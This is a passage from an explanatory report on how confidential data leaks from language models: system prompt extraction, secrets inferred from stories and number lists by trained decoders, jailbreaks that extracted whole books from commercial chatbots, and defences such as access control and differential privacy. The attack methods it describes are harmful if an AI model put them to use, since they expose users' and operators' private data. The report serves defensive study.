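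Li and colleagues therefore also counted how many key terms an attack recovered. When they instructed GPT-4o not to reveal its prompt, their attack's sentence similarity fell only from 81 to 73, but the share of key terms it recovered fell from 50% to 15%. How effective the instruction looks thus depends on the measure. This may be why *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested hand-written requests for the exact prompt, found such instructions effective. However, Li and colleagues had not designed their attack to get past the instruction, and one designed to do so would probably recover more.

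Even a poor reconstruction of a system prompt may help an attacker. Li and colleagues used prompt injection to try to make a chatbot print a fixed sentence. This worked in 13% of cases without an extracted prompt, 77% with the prompt extracted by their attack, and 41% with text from an older method that recovered less than 1% of the key terms. The injected instructions were also worded differently with and without an extracted prompt, so the extracted text may not account for the whole increase.

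### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

Operators can decide what to put in a system prompt without settling these measurement questions. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software risks, advises them in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords, access keys and database details out of it. OWASP says that training a model not to reveal its prompt can help, but does not guarantee that the prompt will stay hidden.

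Suppose an assistant needs a password to look up deliveries in a courier's database. The operator could put the password in the system prompt and let the model include it in each request. A safer design gives the model a lookup tool that accepts only an order number. When the model calls the tool, ordinary software adds the password, sends the request and returns only the delivery date. No jailbreak can then make the model reveal the password, just as none could extract Bruno's record from Anna's session. The software also has to check that the order belongs to the user, as with the patient numbers.

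Rules also need to be enforced outside the prompt. One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt states that a customer may transfer at most $5,000 a day. If the bank's payment software enforces the limit, a customer who extracts the prompt learns only a number that the bank could safely publish. If only the prompt enforces it, a customer may talk the model into a larger transfer without ever seeing the prompt. OWASP therefore considers the main risk to be leaving permissions to the model and storing sensitive data where it doesn't belong, rather than disclosing the prompt's wording.

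Once the prompt contains no secrets, the developer can publish it. Anthropic began doing this for its chat apps in August 2024, starting with three models. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, found that the prompts could serve as documentation the company had never written. The developer does not have to publish everything. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, so someone could still extract unpublished text.

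A proxy prompt is meant for operators who want to keep their system prompt's wording secret because it took a long time to write and a competitor could copy it. In ProxyPrompt, a 2025 method that Zheng and colleagues describe but did not test, the operator replaces the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. An optimisation process searches for new embeddings that keep the model's behaviour much the same on typical questions but do not encode the original wording. An attacker who gets the model to repeat its instructions should then receive something other than the original text.

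This requires access to the model's weights and the ability to feed numbers into it directly, so an operator who uses a model through an ordinary API can't do it. It also protects only the original prompt's wording. If that prompt tells a sales assistant never to offer more than a 15% discount, a good proxy will make the assistant stop at 15% too, and a customer who bargains for long enough can find the limit.

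## Secrets inferred from answers that never state them

A customer might find a sales assistant's discount limit by bargaining over prices, but a secret can also affect replies about other subjects, because a language model computes each token from its whole context. In two 2026 studies, researchers recovered secrets from replies to unrelated requests.

### A secret word and two stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) put a secret word in a model's system prompt with an instruction not to mention or hint at it. The model then wrote a short story on any subject. The 15 secret words included "lighthouse", "patience" and "invoice", and no story contained its secret word. But when the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening and polishes a great lens.

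To detect fainter traces, Holtzman and West gave a second copy of the model, the guesser, two stories with different secrets, named one of the secrets, and asked which story went with it. A guesser that learned nothing from the stories would be right 50% of the time. Some models tended to pick whichever story came first, so the researchers tested each pair in both orders. In a separate test, the guesser saw one story and had up to 20 tries to name the secret word.

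The table shows how often the guesser picked the right story under each of two instructions, and how often it named the exact word under the first instruction.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations | Exact word named, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
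| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

The second instruction told the model to avoid any theme, image or word that a reader might associate with the secret. This pushed every model except DeepSeek well below 50%. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the kitchen wall and drives off too fast. A guesser looking for patience will choose the other story, because almost any story would seem more patient.

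If the stories were unrelated to the secret, the guesser would have been right about 50% of the time. A score of 8.8% means that the stories contain a lot of information about the secret, but the guesser interprets it backwards. Anyone who knows that GPT-5.4 had the second instruction can reverse every guess and be right 91% of the time.

Sonnet's stories show how avoiding a word can reveal it. With the second instruction, Sonnet set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin" and "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. A reader who knew that Sonnet usually chose a lighthouse could work out the secret from the lighthouse's absence.

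The second instruction did help against guessers who had no idea what the secret was. Across all seven models, they named the exact word in only 2 of 210 trials, compared with 45 under the first instruction. But many real secrets have only a few plausible values. A journalist trying to learn which of two companies a bank's client plans to buy is in much the same position as the guesser with two stories.

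### Why a forbidden word affects the story

An instruction to avoid a word puts that word in the context. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for forbidden concepts in the numbers that a model computes between reading its input and choosing a token. In Llama 3.1 8B, simple classifiers could detect a prohibited concept from these numbers even when the reply avoided it. They could also do so when the instruction described the concept without naming it.

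*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) suggests that a model has to keep track of a forbidden answer to check its own text against it, which influences everything it writes. This is plausible, but information inside a model does not always reach the reader. Ramnauth and Scassellati report a measurable effect on the generated text as well, whereas Holtzman and West found no detectable leak in stories by Llama 3.1 8B. The leak appeared in larger models, with guessers reaching 84% on stories by Llama 3.3 70B.

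Leakage also depends on the kind of text. A story requires many arbitrary choices, such as the setting and the main character's job, and a small influence from the secret can decide between options that are about equally likely. Short jokes leaked nothing. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so the joke could not distinguish those secrets from one another. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 leaked clearly.

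Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a second word instead of the secret. With Llama 4, the guesser's accuracy on the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy leaked at 71%. The decoy worked less well on Opus and DeepSeek and not at all on Sonnet. An operator might use decoys to mislead an attacker, but nobody has shown that they work for secrets such as a patient's diagnosis.

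The experiment used single words and creative writing, which makes leaks easier to find than in most business products. With 15 random common nouns, accuracy for the four leakiest models fell to between 60% and 70%. But the guessers had no training for the task, and a better guesser can find more. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself.

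### A decoder trained on the model's own replies

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained a program to find the traces a secret leaves in a particular model's replies. They describe the attack as a game in which a challenger puts a secret in a model's context. The attacker sends a limited number of permitted prompts, sees only the text of the replies, and guesses the secret.

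Before the game, the attacker collects training data from the same model through its public API. The attacker writes a system prompt containing an invented secret, sends ordinary requests and saves the replies, then repeats this with many other secrets. The attacker knows which secret was in the prompt for each reply, and can use these pairs to train a small language model, the decoder, to predict the secret from the reply. During the game, the attacker runs the decoder on replies from the assistant that has the real secret.

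Fairoze and colleagues tested eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The system prompt contained a random number and an instruction never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. None of the models leaked the number in response to 160 direct requests, some of them fairly aggressive.

The decoder still recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, where a guess has a one in 10,000 chance, it recovered the whole number 82% of the time from Opus and 44% from Gemini. With eight digits, it got 41% of individual digits right on Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. When the researchers trained the same decoders on data with shuffled secrets, the advantage over chance almost disappeared, so the decoders had not simply learned a quirk of the test.

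These results are best cases because Fairoze and colleagues chose the prompts and decoder that worked best on each model. The most revealing prompts asked for lists of random numbers with the same number of digits as the secret. For the 82% result, the attacker predicted the first digit from one such list, asked for random numbers starting with that digit, and continued in the same way. Without these follow-up requests, the rate for Opus was 44%. Such requests are harmless in themselves, but it would be unusual for a bank's customer to ask for a hundred random four-digit numbers.

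Prompts for recipes, quizzes or creative paragraphs revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. In another test, Fairoze and colleagues used 178 prompts from real chatbot users and a one-digit secret. After they removed every digit from Opus's replies, a decoder that compared the meaning of the remaining text still identified the secret 61% of the time, where chance was 10%. For GPT-5.4, a decoder that used only the length of the reply was right 41% of the time. The test shows that secrets can leak without lists of numbers, but it is weak evidence about longer secrets, because the decoders had to distinguish only ten possible secrets and had seen all ten in training.

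The attacker's main expense is the practice phase. Fairoze and colleagues estimate that it costs about $5,000 for four-digit secrets on Opus 4.6 and at most $134 for two-digit ones, at August 2026 prices. The attacker pays this only once, because the same decoder then works on replies from any product that uses the same model in a similar way.

### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of the leakage to *suppression*, in which a model produces a protected value less often than it would by chance. They measure it as

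suppression = 1 − (rate at which the secret appears) / (rate expected by chance)

If a model picked two-digit numbers at random, 42 would make up 1% of them. If 42 is the secret and makes up only 0.37%, suppression is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, the average for Opus 4.6. The attacker looks for the number that appears less often than expected. Models favour some numbers even without a secret, so the decoder needs the practice replies to learn how often each number normally appears.

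To recover four-digit secrets, the decoder must be using wider changes in the list as well as the secret's absence. A list of 100 numbers leaves out at least 9,900 of the 10,000 possibilities, so the absence of one number reveals very little. The model may also be avoiding numbers that resemble the secret. The first digit was usually the easiest to recover, which fits this explanation.

Two other findings support a link between suppression and leakage. When the context contained several numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered only the one the model had to protect and did no better than chance on the others. Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more (rank correlation 0.95). This correlation mostly reflects the gap between models that leak a lot and models that hardly leak. Among the leaky models the order is less clear, since GPT-5.4 suppressed its secrets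 slightly more than Opus did but leaked less.

For two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, inferring secrets of four or more digits from their answers never worked better than chance. These models did little to avoid the secret number, so it had little effect on the numbers they produced. This does not make them more trustworthy with secrets in general, because a model that largely ignores an instruction to protect a number may also be easier to persuade to state it.

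The wording of the instruction greatly affected how well the decoder worked on some models. With a long confidentiality policy, the decoder correctly identified 64% of the digits in Opus's two-digit secrets. With a single sentence asking the model to keep the number private, it identified 5%, which is below chance. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily with every wording. The decoder had trained on replies to only one of the five instructions, so part of the drop may have occurred because the other replies were unfamiliar, not because they contained less information.

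A short rule may not be safer. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, a stricter rule reduced leaks when users asked Qwen3 32B to correct a wrong value, but the wording that best resists such requests may also leave the clearest trace in other replies.

### How far the result applies

The attacker has to know the length of the secret, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. This is no obstacle for a card's PIN. The attacker also has to know or guess which model the product uses, although decoders trained on one leaky model worked partly on others. The attacker does not need the exact system prompt.

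The attack also works only if the instruction names the value to be protected. A general request to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid, so the decoder has nothing to recover. However, operators who follow the usual advice to write specific instructions will often name the value.

Other numbers in the context make the attack much harder. In a test with several four-digit numbers in the context, the decoder recovered the secret from Opus or Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 0.3% to 2.3% of cases, which is at least 30 times the chance rate but far below 82%. A real customer file contains dates, amounts and reference numbers, so these lower rates are probably the better guide to what a passive attacker could do today.

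An attacker can also influence the replies. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues crafted prompts to extract a nine-digit US Social Security number from a simulated personal assistant. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 runs with Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model disclosed it in about 350 direct requests. Opus stated the number openly in 69 of its 70 runs, so a filter that searched for it could have blocked most of those replies. The same filter would have found nothing in Gemini's replies, which never stated the number openly.

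### Counting leaked bits

*Mutual information* measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about a secret, averaged over all possible secrets and observations. If *T* is the secret and *Z* is what the attacker sees,

*I*(*Z*; *T*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *Z*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty before the observation and *H*(*T* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty after it, both in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A secret with *K* equally likely values has log₂ *K* bits of uncertainty, so a two-digit secret has 6.64 bits and a four-digit secret has 13.29. In the best case on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret was 0.54 bits, so the replies had revealed about 6.1 bits.

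The same measure explains the odd scores in the story experiment. A choice between two stories gives no information only if it is right 50% of the time. One that is right 79.3% of the time gives about 0.26 bits, and GPT-5.4's score of 8.8% gives about 0.57 bits, more than twice as much.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information to calculate how many queries an attacker needs. If *ε* is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept and *I* is the most information that any query gives on average, the minimum for a secret with many possible values is

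*N*_min = log₂(1/*ε*) / *I*

Suppose the attacker wants to be right 99% of the time, so *ε* is 0.01, and each query gives at most 0.5 bits. The attacker then needs at least 14 queries, because log₂(1/*ε*) = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64, and 6.64 / 0.5 ≈ 13.3.

This is the least that any attacker needs, and it does not show that an attack with 14 queries will succeed. The attacker may never find prompts that give half a bit each, and a second reply may repeat what the first one revealed. For a four-digit secret, a more exact version of the formula takes the number of possible values into account:

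*N*_min = ((1 − *ε*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

With *K* = 10,000, this gives 25 queries. The shorter formula does not apply to a secret with only two possible values. One clear answer can settle which value is correct, as with the yes-or-no questions about diagnoses.

Kaneko and Baldwin compared the bound with attacks on seven models, including attempts to extract system prompts. When the attack adapted to earlier replies, doubling the information per query roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. An operator can increase the number of queries an attack requires by hiding the reasoning and the probabilities.

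A query limit based on the bound may not be safe. Suppose the bank allows each user ten queries in total, on any topic, and each reply reveals at most half a bit about a four-digit PIN. The inequality behind the longer formula still allows a success rate of up to 45% for an attacker guessing the PIN. An attacker with several accounts could also combine the replies.

The larger problem is that nobody knows *I* for a commercial model. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate it by training a neural network to find connections between the replies and the secret. Because the network can miss connections, their method is designed to give a lower bound on the true value, but a guarantee requires an upper bound, which testing cannot provide. If the bank measured 0.1 bits per query but the true value were 0.5, the short formula would give a minimum of 67 queries instead of 14.

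Access control provides a guarantee because Anna's replies contain exactly zero bits about Bruno's record. As *I*, the information each reply reveals about a secret, approaches zero, the minimum number of queries needed to infer the secret grows without limit.

### Adding randomness to the answers

An operator that has to keep the secret in the context could instead limit how much each reply reveals. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output, which a filter can in principle check for. An inferential adversary wants to become more certain of a forbidden fact, and may combine replies that are each acceptable on their own. The paper is mainly about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, but the distinction applies equally to confidential records.

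Glukhov and colleagues propose defending against an inferential adversary by limiting the expected amount of forbidden information in a reply. Randomised response is one way to enforce this limit. The software returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and an empty reply otherwise, where *t* is the permitted leakage divided by the worst-case leakage of a real answer. If a real answer could leak up to 0.5 bits and the operator permits 0.05 bits, then *t* is 0.1, and users get a real answer about one time in ten.

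The limit also has to cover repeated queries. If the leaks from separate queries add up, 100 queries at 0.05 bits each could give an attacker 5 bits. To keep the total for those 100 queries at 0.05 bits, the software would have to return a real answer only once in 1,000 queries, which is too rarely for any hospital to use the assistant. The calculation also requires knowing the most a real answer could leak, which is as hard to establish as *I*.

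Randomised response is deliberately simple, and a better method might waste fewer answers. But Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method with such a limit restricts how useful the replies can be when honest users want similar information to the attacker. If a doctor asks whether a patient can safely take a certain drug, a good answer may depend on the diagnosis that an attacker is trying to infer. The answer to a question about visiting hours doesn't depend on the diagnosis, so a method that could distinguish the two questions would have to restrict only the answer about the drug.

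Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, add randomness more selectively. Someone first labels the secret parts of a document. For each new token, the software runs the model once with the secret parts and once without them, then blends the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the probability that the next word is "insulin" is 40% with the diagnosis included and 2% without it. A blend that gives the first set a weight of 10% puts the probability at 5.8%. The software uses the largest weight that keeps the blend within a set distance of the probabilities produced without the secret.

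This limits the secret's influence for every possible query, including jailbreaks, because the software applies the limit directly to the probabilities. Unlike an instruction or a filter, it provides a mathematical guarantee. At the strictest setting, the secret has no influence, so the operator might as well leave it out of the context. Looser settings give better text but permit more leakage, and the permitted amount grows with every token.

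The guarantee covers only what someone has labelled. If the software hides the word "diabetes" but leaves in a sentence about an insulin pump, an attacker can still infer the diagnosis. The method also needs an extra run of the model for each group of secrets. Like a proxy prompt, it is unavailable to operators who use a model through an ordinary API, because the software has to change the token probabilities.

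### What a check of the replies can support

Companies can check for leaks with a second model, called a judge, that looks for quotations, paraphrases and hints in the replies. Fairoze and colleagues compared a judge with a trained decoder, using 15 facts about one user. They put a random selection of these facts in Opus 4.6's context, gave the model routine tasks such as writing an e-mail, and tested whether the judge and the decoder could identify which facts were in the context.

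At the same 2.4% false-alarm rate, the judge detected 8.2% of the facts that were present and the decoder detected 14.0%. In one case, the context included the fact that the user had read two books about adoption. Opus wrote an e-mail about the user's productivity at work that did not mention adoption or books, and the decoder still detected the fact.

A detection rate of 14% can still help some attackers. Suppose 10% of a company's customers have a certain fact in their files. Among customers flagged by a decoder with these error rates, about 39% would have it. An attacker could not be confident about any one of them, but someone choosing targets for fraud would find the list useful. The study covered only one user's profile, so the rates for other people and other facts could be quite different.

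Such leaks are hard to find by reading because no single reply reveals the secret. Sonnet's story set in the hospital waiting room, for example, does not reveal it on its own. To detect the leak, a reviewer would have to know what the model would have written if the secret had been different.

A supplier can test for this by running the same prompts with different secrets and training a decoder to tell the replies apart. If the decoder succeeds, the supplier has found a leak. Failure shows only that this decoder found no leak with those prompts, and an attacker may have better ones.

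If the supplier of a bank's assistant searches a million of its replies for customers' PINs and finds none, the search shows that those replies did not state a PIN, but not that nobody could infer one from them. The bank can promise that nobody could infer a PIN from the assistant's replies if the model never has access to the PINs and ordinary software checks PINs instead.

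## Books extracted from production models, and differential privacy as a remedy

Keeping customers' PINs out of the context does not protect them if they were in the model's training data. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the training text better, and sometimes it learns to predict a passage well enough to reproduce it. The model can then reproduce that passage in any user's session, because all sessions use the same weights.

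Access control cannot separate one user's information from another's within a model's weights. The rebuilt hospital portal can leave Bruno's record out of Anna's session, but it can't load the model without whatever the model learned about Bruno in training. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that weights store statistical relationships, not information in a database format, so software has no entry for Bruno to lock. An operator can only control access to the model as a whole. Suppose the bank fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) on documents about a planned merger. It can restrict that model to the merger team, but anyone who can use it may be able to extract any of the documents.

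### Memorisation and extraction

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode the passage in some form, and someone extracts the passage by getting the model to reproduce it in its output. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract, so a failed attack does not show that the text is absent from the weights.

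Researchers usually count a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words, because a shorter match could be a coincidence. This threshold suits books better than confidential data. A 16-digit card number is much shorter than 37 words, but a model is very unlikely to produce the right one by chance. A one-word diagnosis is easy to guess, so a model may give the right one without having memorised it.

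Personal data was among the first things researchers extracted. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce people's contact details from its training data. Chatbots at first seemed harder to attack, because developers train them to answer questions rather than just continue a text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After several hundred repetitions, the model began to produce other text. Much of it was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied exactly from the training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that the attack produced training data 150 times more often than normal use did. The chatbot training had made the memorised text less likely to appear,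 but had not removed it.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a weakness of earlier versions of ChatGPT, so the original prompt presumably no longer works. But blocking a prompt does not change what the weights contain. Cooper recounts later experiments in which his co-authors fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API, and the altered model reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles.

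### The book experiments

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether someone could extract whole books from commercial chatbots despite their safeguards. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States and two were in the public domain. An earlier study had found that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had heavily memorised most of them, so the selection made successful extraction more likely.

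In the first phase, the researchers gave the model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini and Grok did so. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers tried the random-letter attack that Feng and colleagues studied, up to 10,000 times. In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model for more, sometimes hundreds of times. They supplied no further text from the book, so anything the model reproduced after the opening had to come from its weights.

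The researchers then compared the output with the book. Software found the passages that matched word for word and in the same order, joined passages separated by only a few words, and discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. If *m* is the number of matching words that remain and |*B*| is the number of words in the book,

near-verbatim recall = *m* / |*B*|

This measure misses short or out-of-order passages, so it probably understates how much the model reproduced. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the second phase.

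| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of three other books, including George Orwell's *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States. But most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. All four models failed to continue the openings of *The Duchess War*, a less famous romance novel, and a novel published on 31 July 2025, after their training had ended. The researchers included the newer novel as a control, and the failure supports their view that the models were recalling the books they reproduced rather than guessing well.

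The low figure for GPT-4.1 does not mean that it had memorised little, because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers extracted more when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. They warn against ranking the four models by these results, because they chose different settings for each one to get as much text as possible.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the attack in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app, but the attack still worked on some of the systems.

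No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models released in 2026. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) covers more books (81) but uses older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1). Its researchers fine-tuned each model to expand plot summaries into full text, then tested it on books outside the fine-tuning data. They reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book.

Cooper, who also worked on the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, argues that this measurement is invalid. It counts runs of only five matching words and pools them over 100 replies for every excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages the models were supposed to recall, so a model could sometimes assemble a match from words in the prompt. In 24 of the 243 results, the paper claimed to have recovered 20% to 51% of the book, although no reply matched its excerpt for more than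 20 words in a row. The researchers did not test books published after the models' training, which would have shown how high the score can go without memorisation.

These objections are convincing about the headline figure, but Cooper accepts that the longest matches, up to about 460 words, are genuine. A customer who is allowed to fine-tune a model may therefore be able to extract text from the developer's earlier training that the ordinary chatbot would withhold.

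### From a famous novel to a private memo

A company worried about an internal memo can't apply the *Harry Potter* result directly. Copies and quotations of the novel are widespread online, so its sentences probably appeared many times in the training data, while the memo may have appeared only once. The researchers also knew how the book began and could check the output against a printed copy. An outsider seeking the memo may not know its first line and can't easily tell a real passage from an invented one. However, an attacker has more reason to pay to extract the memo, because it isn't for sale, whereas a copy of the novel costs much less than the $120 spent extracting it.

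Researchers use the term *k-eidetic memorisation* to describe how often a memorised string appears in the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) defines a string as *k*-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it and it appears in at most *k* training examples. A common phrase may have a *k* of many thousands, and extracting it harms nobody, whereas extracting a name and phone number with a *k* of 1 is a serious privacy failure.

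Text repeated many times in the training data is much easier to extract. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) searched models' output for e-mail addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's e-mails in the models' training data. They recovered 1,191 of the 4,422 addresses that occurred at least 50 times (27%), but only 3 of the 1,806 that occurred once (0.17%). Some of these three may have been guesses, since many company addresses consist of the employee's name. If the same 0.17% rate applied to the addresses of 100,000 patients, about 170 would still leak.

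In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) controlled the number of repetitions themselves. They fine-tuned four small models on data that contained 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers, each between one and 50 times. The attacker knew the text that came just before each value and asked the model to complete it. With ordinary training, the attacker extracted at least half of the values that occurred ten times from Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 3 1B reached that level only at 50 repetitions. An operator therefore can't assume that a number of repetitions found safe for one model is safe for another.

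The text that models repeat from their training data without a targeted attack is mostly harmless. The examples inspected for *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) were typically software licences, code, standard notices and Bible passages.

A memo that occurs only once in the training data is still not guaranteed to be safe, because unusual text can be easier to memorise than ordinary text. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers planted conversations containing different kinds of secret token in a model's training data. Rare tokens caused the most leakage, while the other kinds leaked significantly only when the conversation occurred 16 times. The memo may also occur more often than its author thinks, because every reply to an e-mail can quote the whole message.

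Average memorisation rates can hide such cases. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, measured 200 books separately and found that the share a model had memorised varied enormously between books and between models. If a supplier reports a low average for its training data, the hospital still knows very little about whether the model has memorised a particular patient's letter.

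### A mathematical limit on one record's influence

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the model. It requires randomness in training, so that the same data can lead to many different models, each with some probability. A training procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

for every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for every set *S* of possible models. *M* is the training procedure, so *M*(*D*) is the model that results from training on *D*. P is a probability over the random choices in training, and e is about 2.718. The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which one record can change a probability, and *δ* (delta) is a small extra allowance.

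Suppose *D* contains Bruno's record, *D′* is the same dataset without it, and *S* contains all the models from which a certain attack would extract his phone number. If *ε* is 2, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If the attack has a one in a million chance of succeeding against a model trained without Bruno's record, its chance against a model trained with the record is at most 7.4 in a million, plus *δ*.

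The limit applies to every attack, including repeated attempts, because an attacker can only work with the model that training produced. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a better chance of guessing the number even without Bruno's record in the training data, but including the record can raise that chance by at most the same factor.

However, differential privacy limits only how much the risk increases, so it protects easily guessed secrets poorly. With eight equally likely diagnoses, as in Otroshi Shahreza's records, a guess is right 12.5% of the time. Multiplying by 7.4 gives a maximum chance of 92%. The inequality also limits how far the chance of a wrong answer can fall, which lowers the maximum to 88%, still far too high for a hospital. Real attacks may never reach these worst cases, but a guarantee has to allow for them.

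The usual method is DP-SGD. In ordinary training, software takes a batch of examples, calculates how the weights should change to predict each one better, and combines the results into a single update. DP-SGD shrinks, or "clips", any example's proposed change that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the combined update. The noise mostly hides details that only one example supports, such as Bruno's phone number, but patterns that thousands of examples share, such as the usual structure of a medical letter, still stand out.

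Noor and colleagues found that with clipping alone, the number of repetitions needed to extract half the values rose from 10 to 50 for Llama and from 10 to 20 for Gemma 2, but clipping made no difference to the result for Gemma 3. When they added noise for an *ε* of 5, they extracted no values from any model, not even those repeated 50 times. Only 80 values occurred that often, so this result is compatible with a true extraction rate of up to about 3.7%.

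Differential privacy in training does not protect information in the model's context. If the operator puts Bruno's record in the system prompt, a model trained with differential privacy can repeat it as easily as any other model.

### VaultGemma

A hospital that fine-tunes a model with DP-SGD limits what the model learns from the hospital's records, but the developer's original training text remains unprotected. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) warn in *VaultGemma* that calling such a model private can create a "false sense of security", so they trained a Google model, also called VaultGemma, with differential privacy from the start. It has 1 billion parameters and was the largest open-weight model trained this way when it was released. Noor and colleagues still used it as their privately pretrained model in 2026, and no larger successor seems to have appeared.

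VaultGemma's guarantee has an *ε* of at most 2 and a *δ* of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, each of which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. Each training update used about 518,000 sequences. The noise added to each update had a standard deviation in each direction of about 0.61 times the largest change one sequence could cause.

A buyer can ignore *δ* only if it is far below one divided by the number of records. A procedure that simply published each sequence with probability *δ* would satisfy the definition of differential privacy. VaultGemma's dataset had 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so even with its tiny *δ*, such a procedure would publish one or two sequences on average. DP-SGD does not fail in this way.

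Sinha and colleagues also tested VaultGemma for memorisation. They took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50, allowing for small differences. They found no memorised text, whereas every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some.

Differential privacy made the model much weaker. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, from 2019. The first three rows are percentages of correct answers reported by Sinha and colleagues. The last row is the estimated percentage of factual statements in the models' texts about AI that were correct, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

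| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct statements about AI (FactScore) | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as roughly equal to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training method. The large drop in general knowledge is expected, however, because the noise added during training hides facts that only a few documents mention, whether or not they are private.

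### Facts repeated across many records

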